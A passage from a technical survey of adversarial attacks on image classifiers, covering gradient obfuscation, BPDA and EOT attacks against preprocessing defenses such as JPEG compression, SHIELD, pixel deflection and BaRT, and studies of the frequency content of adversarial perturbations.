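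Defense-GAN, which rebuilds each image with a generative model before classification, showed the same symptom in practice. Its designers' attack had no limit on the L2 norm, yet it fooled even the most vulnerable version only 30 percent of the time. Athalye and colleagues took this as evidence that the attack was broken.

The study warned that the signs can reveal a problem but cannot rule one out. Researchers nevertheless began to use them as a checklist, and some still do. *MPD-SGR* (2025), for instance, checks for them in a spiking neural network, which computes with brief pulses.

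In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found a counterexample in parametric noise injection, a defense that adds random noise inside the network and had passed all five checks. On 100 ImageNet classes, with a perturbation budget of 2/255, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 had 65.4 percent accuracy under ten-step PGD, and adding noise to its weights raised that to 70.3 percent. When the attacker averaged each gradient over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 62.7 percent, lower than without the noise.

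Pintor and colleagues automated some of the checks. Their software recommends BPDA if the gradient is zero or cannot be computed. It also measures the loss at 100 random points extremely close to the image, and recommends EOT if the loss differs by 10 percent or more on average. Another check looks for images that fool the attacker's substitute model but not the real system. They compare this approach to software testing, which can find known kinds of bug but cannot show that a program has none. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) objects to yes-or-no tests and proposes measuring the degree of gradient masking instead.

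### Seven of nine defenses

Athalye and colleagues examined all nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed robustness to white-box attacks without a mathematical proof, so they did not choose only defenses they expected to break. The table shows accuracy under their attacks.

| Method | How it works | Gradient problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Encodes pixel values as zeros and ones | Shattered | 0% |
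| Guo and colleagues' transformations | Process the image before classification | Shattered, stochastic | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Detects adversarial images from distances to other images | Shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Randomly switches off units in the network | Stochastic | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position | Stochastic | 0% |
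| PixelDefend | Cleans the image with a generative model | Vanishing or exploding | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Rebuilds the image with a generative model | Vanishing or exploding | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on PGD examples | None found | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Also trains on examples made for an earlier network | None found | 15% |

The figures are not a ranking because the datasets and budgets differ. For example, Defense-GAN was tested on MNIST, the easiest dataset, and cascade adversarial training was tested with half the budget used for ordinary adversarial training.

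Seven of the nine methods relied on obfuscated gradients. According to the study, the attacks fully circumvented six of these and partly circumvented the seventh, Defense-GAN. The detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality does not quite fit the list, since its designers had not proposed it as a defense.

The PixelDefend result is relevant to any computationally intensive preprocessor. The PixelDefend paper had dismissed an attack on the whole system because backpropagating through the cleaning step would take too much computation and the gradients would vanish. BPDA avoids both problems by skipping that step in the backward pass.

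For Defense-GAN, Athalye and colleagues also searched among the images its generative model can produce. They found adversarial examples there for every test image, with a mean distortion only 1.46 times what the undefended classifier required. A perfect version of the defense would leave these examples unchanged and so would fail. The actual program reconstructs images imperfectly, and part of its remaining accuracy comes from these errors, which disturbed the adversarial examples. BPDA had a success rate of only 45 percent against it.

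### How much the attacker should know

A defender could reply that these attacks assume too much. Athalye and colleagues' attacker knows the network's weights and the whole preprocessing procedure, except for the random values drawn for a particular image. Few real attackers know this much. Guo and colleagues measured performance against attackers unaware of the preprocessing, and the 2018 attacks do not invalidate those figures.

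The reply is weaker for Guo and colleagues' proposal than for a more modest one, because they had appealed to Kerckhoffs's principle, which rules out relying on secrecy. They also wrote that the kind of g they recommended makes the system difficult to attack even for someone who knows both the classifier and g, and the new attacks tested that claim directly.

Athalye and colleagues accept that a defender may keep some things secret, but they think a convincing defense should at least assume that the attacker knows the network's design and training method and can submit images to the system. They reject limits on the attacker's computation, such as allowing only a few thousand attack steps. They argue that a defense that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second.

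BPDA with the identity also needs less knowledge of the preprocessor than the term "white-box" suggests. Mucsányi and colleagues note that an attacker who can run a deterministic transformation doesn't have to know what it does. Their sample code for JPEG has a backward function that returns the gradient it receives. Even so, they consider the attacks in this field far too strong in general, and recommend more work on black-box attackers and on image changes that aren't designed to cause errors.

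## Whether adversarial perturbations are high-frequency noise

Backward pass differentiable approximation works whatever the adversarial perturbation looks like. Many designers of blurring and compression defenses, however, relied on the theory that a perturbation has most of its energy in high spatial frequencies, meaning patterns that repeat every few pixels, while the content that identifies an object is mostly in lower ones. A low-pass operation such as a blur would then remove the perturbation and spare the content. Gu and Rigazio inferred in 2014 that perturbations were mostly high-frequency because blurring reduced errors. *FeatureLens* (2025), a method for detecting adversarial images, still assumes that perturbations tend to amplify high frequencies.

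Researchers have since measured the frequencies of adversarial perturbations directly, and their results seem to conflict. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) notes that some studies find networks more vulnerable to high-frequency changes, while others report successful attacks that use only low frequencies. Both can be true, because attacks can also succeed at frequencies that an ordinary attack doesn't use. The frequencies an ordinary attack uses can also change when a developer trains the network for robustness or on filtered images.

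### Reading a frequency spectrum

The two-dimensional Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of striped wave patterns. For a grayscale image with N×N pixel values x(m, n), each pattern has a coefficient

F(u, v) = Σₘ Σₙ x(m, n) · e^(−2πi(um + vn)/N)

Here u and v count how many times the pattern repeats along each side of the image. In a 32×32 image with v = 0, the pattern for u = 2 has stripes that repeat every 16 pixels, and the pattern for u = 16 flips sign at every pixel. The magnitude of F(u, v) measures how strong the pattern is, and its square is the pattern's energy. Apart from a constant factor, the energies add up to the sum of the squared pixel values. Some researchers use JPEG's DCT instead, but apply it to the whole image at once.

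Plots of a spectrum usually put the lowest frequencies at the center, so frequency increases with the distance √(u² + v²) from it. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) averages the spectrum over rings around the center to get a single curve over frequency.

Most of a photograph's energy lies near the center of its spectrum, where the frequencies are low. Random noise has a flat spectrum, with equal energy on average at every point. In a 32×32 spectrum, the central 16×16 square contains the waves that repeat roughly every 4 pixels or more slowly in both directions. That square has only a quarter of the points, so three quarters of the noise's energy lies outside it. Random noise is therefore high-frequency compared with a photograph, even though its spectrum is flat.

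### Where ordinary attacks put their energy

In one of the best-known measurements, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, 2019) ran PGD on every test image and averaged the spectra of the successful perturbations. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, the average was about equally strong at all frequencies. They describe these perturbations as more high-frequency only relative to natural images.

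In *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*, Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021) also found a nearly flat perturbation spectrum on CIFAR-10, using a different gradient-based attack with a budget of 0.03. A blur would remove much of such a perturbation but leave a substantial part.

Whether adversarial perturbations are high-frequency depends on the dataset. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, attacked ResNet-18 classifiers with PGD and computed the discrete cosine transform of the gradient of the highest logit with respect to the perturbation. On CIFAR-10, the gradient was strongest toward the high frequencies. On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a smaller version with 200 classes, it was strongest in the low and middle frequencies. The pattern was similar with another type of network and with an L2 attack.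 It also persisted when they shrank the ImageNet images before training, so image size alone does not explain the difference between datasets.

These datasets also differ in which frequencies a classifier needs. Maiya and colleagues trained networks on images from which they had randomly removed 90 percent of the lowest quarter of the frequencies. Accuracy fell by about 2 percent on CIFAR-10, 10 percent on TinyImageNet and 35 percent on ImageNet.

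For CIFAR-10, the gradient in this study leans toward high frequencies, while the perturbations in the other two have flat spectra. The difference may come partly from what each study measured. Taking the sign of each gradient entry, as PGD does, changes the spectrum. The sign of a sine wave is a square wave, which has about 19 percent of its energy at higher frequencies than the original. Maiya and colleagues mention this effect in their own frequency-limited attacks. They also adjusted the contrast of their plots with histogram equalization, which makes small differences look larger.

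The type of network also affects how high-frequency the perturbations are. *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2020) traces the high frequencies to the small filters in convolutional networks. A filter only a few pixels wide cannot respond to a narrow range of low frequencies alone, because it covers too little of each wave. Stacking such filters strengthens the tendency toward high frequencies.

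To test this, they hid a faint high-frequency signal in CIFAR-10 images that identified the class. A linear network with three layers of small filters learned to use the signal and reached 98.5 percent accuracy. A fully connected linear network of the same depth stayed at 41 percent, about the same as without the signal. Networks with small filters but separate weights at each position also made little use of it, so the bias seems to require both small filters and applying the same filter across the image.

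They then compared a convolutional ResNet-18 with vision transformers, all with about 80 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. The PGD perturbations for the transformers had more energy in low frequencies than those for the ResNet. This difference did not make the transformers robust, as the attack still succeeded on at least 99.7 percent of images.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, reached a similar conclusion by filtering finished adversarial images. They started with only the lowest frequencies and gradually added higher ones. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy first rose to about 40 percent as the image became clearer, then fell to 0 as the middle and high frequencies of the perturbation returned. For transformers, the low and middle frequencies already caused much of the loss in accuracy.

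They recommend filtering out the middle and high frequencies to protect convolutional networks. But the attacks were static, and even so the best setting recovered only about 40 percent accuracy.

Maiya and colleagues point out another weakness in filtering tests. Removing low frequencies to test whether they carry the perturbation also removes much of the information that identifies the object, so accuracy will fall in any case. They argue that the early success of blurring was therefore weak evidence about where perturbations lie. Chen, Yang and colleagues partly avoided this problem by swapping frequencies between a clean image and its adversarial copy, so that no frequency band was missing. The middle and high frequencies of the adversarial copy again caused most of the loss of accuracy in an ordinary ResNet-18.

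These spectra depend on the attack method, which the attacker chooses. Yin and colleagues warn that the question of whether adversarial perturbations are high-frequency is not well defined without specifying the attack. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), for example, describes an attack that changes an image through the internal code of a generative model, whose decoder tends to produce smooth patterns. The resulting perturbations have most of their energy near the lowest frequencies, while perturbations from attacks that change pixels directly have energy spread over a wider range of frequencies.

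### How a blur changes the best perturbation

A linear classifier shows why an attacker would move to lower frequencies. Suppose the defender blurs the image x with a matrix B, and the classifier computes the score w·Bx. A perturbation δ changes the score by

w · Bδ = (Bᵀw) · δ

If the L2 norm of δ can be at most ε, the attacker lowers the score most by pointing δ directly against Bᵀw:

δ = −ε · Bᵀw / ‖Bᵀw‖₂

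For a symmetric blur, Bᵀ equals B away from the borders of the image, so the best perturbation points in the opposite direction to the blurred weight vector. A blur multiplies the strength of each wave by a factor b between 0 and 1, so a wave with strength a in w has a strength proportional to b·a in the perturbation.

One example combines a Gaussian blur with σ = 1 pixel and a weight vector made of three waves of different frequencies. The last two columns show how the attacker divides the perturbation's energy among the waves.

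| Wave repeats every | Strength in w | Kept by the blur | Energy, attack on classifier alone | Energy, attack on blur and classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | 1 | 93% | 5% | 72% |
| 4 pixels | 2 | 29% | 19% | 28% |
| 2 pixels | 4 | 0.7% | 76% | Less than 0.1% |

Without the blur, the best attack lowers the score by 4.58ε. The blur reduces the effect of that perturbation to 0.48ε, so a static test would suggest that the attacker now needs a perturbation 9.5 times as large. Attacking the blur and classifier together lowers the score by 1.09ε, so the true factor is about 4.2, assuming the blur leaves the clean score unchanged.

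Even this smaller gain depends on the classifier giving most weight to the fastest wave. If the strengths were 4, 2 and 1 instead, the best attack would lower the score by 4.58ε without the blur and 3.75ε with it. Blurring would provide little protection, even though it would still remove the fastest wave almost completely.

The same reasoning applies to each small step of an attack on a neural network, with the gradient in place of w. This is consistent with Carlini and Wagner's finding that a 3×3 averaging filter did not increase the distortion their attack needed.

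### Attacks limited to low frequencies

An attacker can also choose the frequencies in advance, without knowing the exact blur. In *Defending against Adversarial Images using Basis Functions Transformations*, Shaham, Garritano and colleagues (2018) derived a white-box attack that builds the perturbation only from chosen patterns, such as the lowest-frequency waves. They used it in a study of five defenses, including low-pass filtering and JPEG compression, and JPEG did best in most settings.

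Guo, Frank and Weinberger (*Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, 2018) measured how much an attack weakens when limited to low frequencies. They took the DCT of the gradient, discarded the high-frequency coefficients, and ran the Carlini–Wagner attack with the rest. The next table gives their ImageNet results, with the average squared error converted to a root-mean-square change on a 0–255 scale.

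| Frequencies allowed along each side | Values the attacker can adjust | Success rate | Typical change per pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 150,528 | 100% | 1.3 levels |
| Lowest eighth | 2,352 | 100% | 2.1 levels |
| Lowest sixteenth | 588 | 95.5% | 3.2 levels |
| Lowest thirty-second | 147 | 56.0% | 3.2 levels |

The attack still succeeded on every image when it could adjust only one sixty-fourth of the original values. The perturbation had to be about 1.6 times as large but remained imperceptible.

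Low frequencies also helped an attacker who could see only the system's labels. The boundary attack starts from an image that the system already mislabels and moves it toward the original in random steps, keeping only those that leave the label wrong. With ordinary random noise, it made no progress against JPEG at quality 75 or rounding to 3 bits. When Guo, Frank and Weinberger used low-frequency noise instead, the average change fell to about 8 levels per pixel value after 30,000 queries. The attacker did not need to know which defense was in use. *Guessing Smart* (2018) modified the same attack with smooth noise patterns from computer graphics, on the reasoning that existing defenses filter high-frequency noise.

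Restricting an attack to low frequencies also gives it fewer values to search, which might be the real reason it works. To separate the two effects, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (*On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, 2019) limited an iterative attack to equal-sized sets of low, middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies. They tested it on the preprocessors from the four best defenses at NIPS 2017, each placed in front of the same adversarially trained ImageNet network. The preprocessors were a trained denoiser, Xie and colleagues' random resizing, a mix of geometric changes such as rotation, and median smoothing.

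The attacker computed the perturbations on the network alone, with a budget of 16/255 for untargeted attacks. Low-frequency perturbations worked better than those restricted to any other set of frequencies, and much better than unrestricted ones. Against them, the winning team's denoiser added no protection beyond the network's own. The defenses failed even this static test because they did not remove the frequencies that contained the perturbation.

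Low-frequency attacks are not stronger in general, though. Restricting the white-box attack to low frequencies made it weaker against an ordinary ImageNet network. It also weakened attacks on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, which misclassified 12.9 percent of images without an attack, 54.6 percent under the full attack, and 26.5 percent when the attacker could use only 16 of the 1,024 frequencies per color channel. Sharma and colleagues conclude that low frequencies help attackers mainly against ImageNet defenses that had reduced vulnerability to other frequencies.

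They also found that the low-frequency perturbations were visible at 16/255, while unrestricted ones with the same budget were not. A defender could fairly object that perturbations with equal L∞ budgets are not always equally hidden. This objection does not apply to the white-box tests by Guo, Frank and Weinberger, which used much smaller perturbations, and Maiya and colleagues also judged low-frequency perturbations imperceptible on the larger datasets.

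More recent systems are vulnerable to both low-frequency and high-frequency perturbations. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) attacked vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on 400 samples with a perturbation budget of 8/255. PGD succeeded on 79 percent of samples when limited to low frequencies and on 82 percent when limited to high frequencies.

### After robust training or filtering

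Adversarial training changes which perturbations fool a network. Yin and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-10, the perturbations for an adversarially trained network were mostly low-frequency, with a spectrum resembling that of natural images. A low-pass filter in front of such a network would therefore leave much of the perturbation intact. In 2025, Chen, Yang and colleagues found the same shift, with low and middle frequencies causing most of the harm to their adversarially trained networks.

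Maiya and colleagues dispute the broader claim that adversarial training moves a network's weak points from high frequencies to low ones. They attacked one frequency at a time and found this shift only on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, adversarial training improved robustness across the spectrum without changing the overall pattern. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) similarly found that ordinary CIFAR networks were vulnerable at both low and high frequencies, and TinyImageNet networks mainly at low ones. It attributes the perturbation's spectrum to both the dataset and the model's bias toward certain frequencies. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, add the training method and the type of network to these factors.

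Training on filtered images also changes the perturbation's frequencies. Bernhard and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images that kept only the central 12×12 square of the spectrum. Adversarial perturbations against this network were mostly low-frequency, as expected from the linear example.

They also tried to make networks rely on low frequencies by penalizing differences between an image's logits and those of its low-pass copy. The table shows the best robust accuracy they reached against PGD with a budget of 0.03. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Small ImageNet is their own ten-class selection. For the last column, they also penalized differences from the logits of a high-pass copy.

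| Dataset | Low-frequency penalty | Both penalties |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 41% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 12% |
| Small ImageNet | 0% | 36% |

The low-frequency penalty helped only on SVHN, where most of the useful information was in low frequencies. An ordinary SVHN network was also insensitive to very high-frequency noise. On the other two datasets, relying on low frequencies alone gave no robustness, and the best results came from using both low and high frequencies.

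Low-pass filtering also removes high-frequency detail that helps networks classify ordinary images. When Yin and colleagues trained networks with a low-pass filter on their inputs, clean-image accuracy fell from 96.3 to 92.4 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 76.2 to 70.8 percent on ImageNet. In another experiment, ImageNet networks reached over 50 percent accuracy using only high-frequency detail that people can barely see.

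Recent studies give further reason not to treat low-frequency perturbations as a sign of robustness. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, trained a simple classifier on the internal features of a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise. PGD perturbations for this classifier had a low-frequency spectrum much like those for an adversarially trained network. The classifier withstood small perturbations better than an ordinary one, but needed adversarial training to be competitive against larger ones. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* also separates spatial-frequency reliance from robustness, in convolutional networks trained using neural data.

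## Repairs and successors, 2018 to 2026

JPEG's standard quantization tables are poorly suited to removing a perturbation that spreads over all frequencies, because they use small steps at low frequencies and so let low-frequency perturbations mostly through. *Feature Distillation* (Liu, Liu et al., 2018) presented a table designed for neural networks instead of human viewers. It was one of several repairs that researchers tried around the time backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) and expectation over transformation (EOT) defeated the first preprocessing defenses.

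### A quantization table for networks

Liu and colleagues measured the DCT coefficients of FGSM perturbations and found them spread almost at random over all 64 frequencies. Their quantization table therefore has only two step sizes. The 15 frequencies whose coefficients vary most in natural images get a step of 20, because a classifier probably relies on them most, and the other 49 get a step of 30. Standard JPEG at quality 75 uses steps from 5 to about 60 for brightness.

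In the one-pass version of the defense, the defender applies the new quantization table to each incoming image. In the two-pass version, the camera also compresses the image with the same table before an attacker can alter it. Every clean coefficient is then already a multiple of its quantization step, so the second pass removes any change to a coefficient smaller than half a step.

If the attacker changes each pixel value by at most ε, no coefficient can change by more than 8ε, so a quantization step larger than 16ε removes the whole perturbation. A step of 20 therefore removes any change of 1 level per pixel value, but not all changes of 2 levels, because brightening a whole block by 2 moves one coefficient by 16. Within that small range, the argument holds even for an adaptive attacker, apart from small errors when the decoder rounds pixels to whole numbers. It holds because the clean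 coefficients lie far from a rounding boundary, as do the clean pixel values of black-and-white MNIST digits. But the defender has to control the camera and get the picture before the attacker does.

Accuracy against six static attacks on MobileNet, a small ImageNet network, averaged 56 percent with one pass and 91 percent with two. Liu and colleagues then ran BPDA against the one-pass version on 100 images, using Inception-v3 and 100 attack steps. "Doubled" and "tripled" refer to the step sizes.

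| Preprocessing | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under BPDA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 0% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 74% | 0% |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 68% | 34% |
| JPEG, quality 10 | 61% | 45% |
| Feature distillation | 77% | 10% |
| Feature distillation, steps doubled | 76% | 42% |
| Feature distillation, steps tripled | 74% | 60% |

The paper's abstract reports about 60 percent accuracy under BPDA with a loss of about 1 point on clean images, but these figures come from different versions. The version with 60 percent accuracy under BPDA lost 4 points on clean images, and the version that lost 1 point kept only 10 percent accuracy under attack.

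The new table seems to give a better trade-off than ordinary JPEG. How much robustness it gives is less certain, because the attack used the released BPDA code, which treats compression as the identity in the backward pass. This approximation is rough when the quantization steps are as large as 60 and 90. Reich's tests on ordinary JPEG showed that a poor approximation can greatly overstate robustness, so the 60 percent figure is best taken as an upper limit.

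### Random compression in every block

In *SHIELD*, Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2018) kept the standard JPEG tables but randomly chose a quality of 20, 40, 60 or 80 for each 8×8 block. Four networks, each retrained on images compressed at one of these qualities, then vote on the label. This needs much less computation than the 81 votes of their earlier ensemble, and compressing all 50,000 ImageNet validation images took 150 seconds.

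| Accuracy | No defense | JPEG, quality 100 | JPEG, quality 20 | SHIELD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 75.6% | 75.0% | 67.7% | 72.1% |
| Carlini–Wagner L2, κ = 0 | 10.3% | 74.4% | 67.3% | 71.9% |
| DeepFool | 9.8% | 74.4% | 67.3% | 71.9% |
| Iterative FGSM, 4 levels | 7.5% | 52.5% | 62.4% | 65.6% |
| FGSM, 4 levels | 18.4% | 44.0% | 55.8% | 59.3% |

Even JPEG at quality 100, which barely changes a picture, undid almost every Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool example, so those two rows don't show whether a defense is good or bad. The FGSM rows are more informative, and SHIELD did better in them than any single JPEG setting.

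All these attacks were computed on the original network, without compression. Das and colleagues described BPDA and Shin and Song's differentiable JPEG but tested neither. They thought it unclear whether differentiable JPEG would work against SHIELD's extra randomness.

A 299×299 image has 1,444 blocks, counting partial ones, so there are about 10^869 possible combinations of quality levels. But as with random resizing, the attacker only has to sample them. Each block also resembles the original at all four levels, so the identity function remains a usable substitute for the compression.

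Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques*, ran BPDA against SHIELD's random compression in front of a standard Inception-v3. After 50 rounds, accuracy was below 5 percent, and the attack made the model predict the attacker's chosen label on more than 90 percent of images. The attack did not need to average over the random compression qualities. The test apparently left out SHIELD's four retrained networks, though retraining does not hide gradients. In the same comparison, feature distillation kept accuracy at about 40 percent.

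### Pixel deflection

Prakash, Moran and colleagues tried a different kind of randomness in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*. Their defense overwrites a random pixel with another from a small window around it. It does this 100 times, changing about 0.1 percent of the image, and mostly avoids the area where the object seems to be.

A wavelet filter then removes the speckle. Wavelets are short wave patterns, each confined to one part of the image. The filter reduces the magnitude of every wavelet coefficient by a threshold and sets those below the threshold to zero, which removes faint patterns and slightly weakens strong ones.

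With a majority vote over ten runs, the defense raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 20.0 to 81.5 percent under FGSM and from 4.8 to 98.0 percent under Carlini–Wagner, and it lost only about 1 point on clean images. Pixel deflection without the wavelet filter still reached 79.7 percent under FGSM. Overwriting one pixel in a thousand can't remove a perturbation that covers the whole picture, so most of those adversarial images must have been so close to the decision boundary that almost any disturbance would have corrected them.

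Prakash and colleagues made their defense non-differentiable because they knew that attackers could differentiate through smoother ones. It lasted about three months before Athalye and Carlini (2018) broke it in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*. They used BPDA for the pixel replacement and ran PGD with a budget of 4/255, smaller than those in the original tests. The attack reduced accuracy to 0 percent. A targeted version succeeded on 97 percent of images, where success meant that the classifier gave the chosen label nine times out of ten.

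They also attacked a trained denoising network from the same conference. Because the network was differentiable and deterministic, ordinary PGD through the whole system was enough to reduce accuracy to 0 percent and achieve 100 percent targeted success.

For both defenses, "white-box" had meant an attacker who knows the classifier but is unaware of the defense. The denoiser's designers acknowledged that Carlini and Wagner would call such attacks "oblivious". Athalye and Carlini replied that the oblivious attacker was meant only as an extremely weak one, useful for showing that some defenses fail even against it. Many published defenses already withstood oblivious attacks, so another that did the same added little.

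### Moving the image away from itself

BPDA with the identity assumes that a preprocessor g barely changes its input, so g(x) ≈ x. Qiu and colleagues wanted to violate that assumption. They sought a preprocessor that keeps the classifier's labels, changes the pixels a lot, gives a different result each time, and has no derivative.

They got this by combining feature distillation, which has no usable derivative, with a random distortion that provides the remaining properties. The distortion lays a grid over the image, stretches or squeezes each cell by a random amount, and crops or pads the result to the original size. The picture looks slightly warped, but nearly every pixel has moved. The output scored 0.31 for similarity to the input, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.85 for SHIELD. The classifier still labeled 95 percent of clean images correctly.

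The tests used 100 ImageNet images and allowed a root-mean-square change of up to 0.05, about 13 levels out of 255. An attack succeeded only if the classifier gave a particular wrong label.

| Attack on feature distillation and random distortion | Accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 57% | 2% |
| BPDA with EOT | 58% | 7% |
| EOT on the distortion alone, 50 rounds | 40% | 40% |
| EOT on the distortion alone, 10,000 rounds | 8% | 90% |

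In the last two rows, the attacker ignored feature distillation when computing gradients and checked after each round whether the current image also fooled the full system. This "semi-brute-force" attack, as Qiu and colleagues call it, took almost 20 hours to reach a 90 percent success rate, which they consider impractical. In their abstract, they nevertheless claim a success rate below 7 percent for the strongest attacks, even after dozens of hours of computation.

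An attack that ignores half the defense shouldn't beat one that accounts for all of it. If it does, the second attack probably has a bad gradient, likely because it mishandles the distortion. Suppose the distortion moves a detail from column 50 to column 58, and the classifier's gradient shows that column 58 of the processed image should be darker. An attacker who treats the distortion as the identity function darkens column 58 of the original, which holds a different detail. With the correct derivative, the attacker darkens column 50.

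For a fixed random draw, the distortion can be differentiated just like a random resize, so only the compression step needs a substitute derivative. The natural test would be an attack that runs the real preprocessor in the forward pass, then uses exact gradients for the distortion and treats the compression as the identity in the backward pass. The published results don't look like they came from such an attack.

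More compression did slow the semi-brute-force method. With feature distillation applied three times, the method needed 216 rounds to reach 30 percent and hadn't reached 50 percent after 10,000 rounds. But the attack ran without information about the compression, so these counts measure how long guessing takes.

### A barrage of transformations

*Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense* (Raff, Sylvester and colleagues, 2019) presented BaRT, a defense that draws several operations for each image from a pool of 25 and applies them in random order with random settings. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) lists the main groups of operations, including JPEG compression, swirling, noise, zooming, color changes and denoising. BaRT's designers had confirmed that they could defeat each operation on its own every time, but they hoped that no single perturbation could survive all the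 combinations.

The researchers tested an attack that combined EOT, with up to 40 draws per step, and BPDA. For BPDA, they trained small neural networks to imitate the operations and backpropagated through those networks instead of using the identity. NVIDIA, one of the partners, gives the main ImageNet results in its post *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)*.

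| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Top-5 accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Inception-v3 with adversarial training | 78% | 1.5% | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 with BaRT, 5 operations | 65% | 16% | 51% |
| ResNet-50 with BaRT, 10 operations | 65% | 36% | 57% |

The paper's advertised 24-fold improvement is the ratio of 36 to 1.5, and it is so large largely because the adversarially trained network used for comparison was very weak. With ten operations, targeted attacks never succeeded. The experiments took almost a year of computing time on NVIDIA's DGX machines. The post presents this as a further advantage, comparing it to cryptography, where a code is secure enough if breaking it takes too much computation.

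Three years later, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner re-examined BaRT in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*. They had to rebuild it because its designers could not release the code, though they helped with details. They tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, using 40-step PGD attacks with a budget of 16/255 that differed only in their gradient approximation.

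| Version of BaRT | Clean accuracy | Imitation networks | Identity | Exact gradients where they exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 operations | 88.1% | 52.3% | 36.5% | 25.2% |
| 21 differentiable operations | 87.4% | 65.3% | 41.3% | 26.1% |

The imitation networks had taken the most effort and performed worst. Ignoring the operations in the backward pass did better, and using the true derivative wherever one existed did best.

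One reason is that the networks' filters were small, so each output pixel could depend only on input pixels up to 11 positions away. Cropping and enlarging a 224×224 image moves many pixels much further than that, so the network could not have learned to imitate it. The networks were also trained on unaltered images, but in the attack they received images that other operations had already altered. Since the attacker multiplies the derivatives of all the operations together, one bad approximation can spoil the whole gradient.

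### What a better attack changed

Sitawarin and colleagues then tested whether a well-chosen barrage could work. They assembled 33 operations, replaced the non-differentiable ones with smooth versions, and searched automatically for the settings that best resisted attack. At a budget of 16/255, the tuned defense kept 70.8 percent accuracy against the standard EOT attack but only 6.3 percent against their own attack.

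The difference comes down to noise in the gradient. If σ is the typical error of the gradient estimate and T the number of steps, theory for simple (smooth and convex) problems puts the attacker's remaining error at about

1/T + σ/√T

When the gradient is noisy, the second term dominates, and the attacker needs four times as many steps to halve that term. A defense with very noisy gradients can therefore look strong only because the attack stopped early. Sitawarin and colleagues reduced the noise in three ways.

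The new attack changes the loss. The standard attack averages the cross-entropy loss over the random draws. The slope of that loss with respect to the true class's logit is 1 − p, where p is the probability of the true class, so a draw with p = 0.999 gets a weight of 0.001, while one with p = 0.1 gets 0.9. A few draws therefore dominate the average, and the ones that still resist the attack have little effect on it. The new attack averages the logits first and then maximizes the lead of the highest-scoring wrong class over the true class, which gives every draw equal weight.

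They also changed how the gradient flows through the network. A ResNet is a chain of blocks, each with a shortcut that carries the block's input around it. Halving the gradient that goes through the blocks gives the shortcuts more influence and makes the gradients from different draws more consistent.

The last change was to add momentum, where the attacker adds each new gradient to a fading sum of the earlier ones, so that random errors partly cancel and the consistent part builds up. The best fading rate varied from one defense to another, so the attack averaged six sums with different rates.

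| Attack on the tuned defense | Accuracy on Imagenette |
|---|---|
| None | 89.0% |
| AutoAttack with 10 draws | 85.5% |
| Standard EOT | 70.8% |
| New loss and shortcut weighting, no momentum | 51% |
| Averaged momentum, without the new loss | 23% |
| All three changes | 6.3% |

AutoAttack, a widely used package of four attacks, did worst of all. It usually stops as soon as the classifier makes one mistake, but with a random defense that mistake may be due to chance, and the classifier can easily label the same input correctly on the next random draw.

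Even the best attack needed more than 1,000 steps before accuracy leveled off, compared with the 40 used in the test of BaRT. At 10 draws per step, that is at least 10,000 gradients per image, fewer than the 30,000 that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used against random resizing in 2018. The heavy computation that was supposed to protect BaRT was partly due to an inefficient attack.

The tuned defense did better on CIFAR-10, keeping 29.9 percent accuracy at 8/255, where an ordinary network has 0 percent. This is a real gain unless someone finds a better attack. Adversarial training without any random operations reached 45.3 percent with about the same clean accuracy.

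Sitawarin and colleagues combined the tuned defense with adversarial training, but this didn't close the gap. Robust accuracy rose to 41.3 percent on CIFAR-10 but only to 8.7 percent on Imagenette. Adversarial training works only if the attack used in training finds good adversarial examples. The noise that hinders attackers also makes those examples harder to find during training, and the researchers could run only 50 attack steps per image.

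### Why retraining takes the protection away

Most of these defenses retrain the classifier on processed images, because random processing would otherwise cost too much clean accuracy. Gao and colleagues argued in 2022 that this step undoes the defense. Let t be one random draw of the preprocessing. The classifier F is invariant to it if

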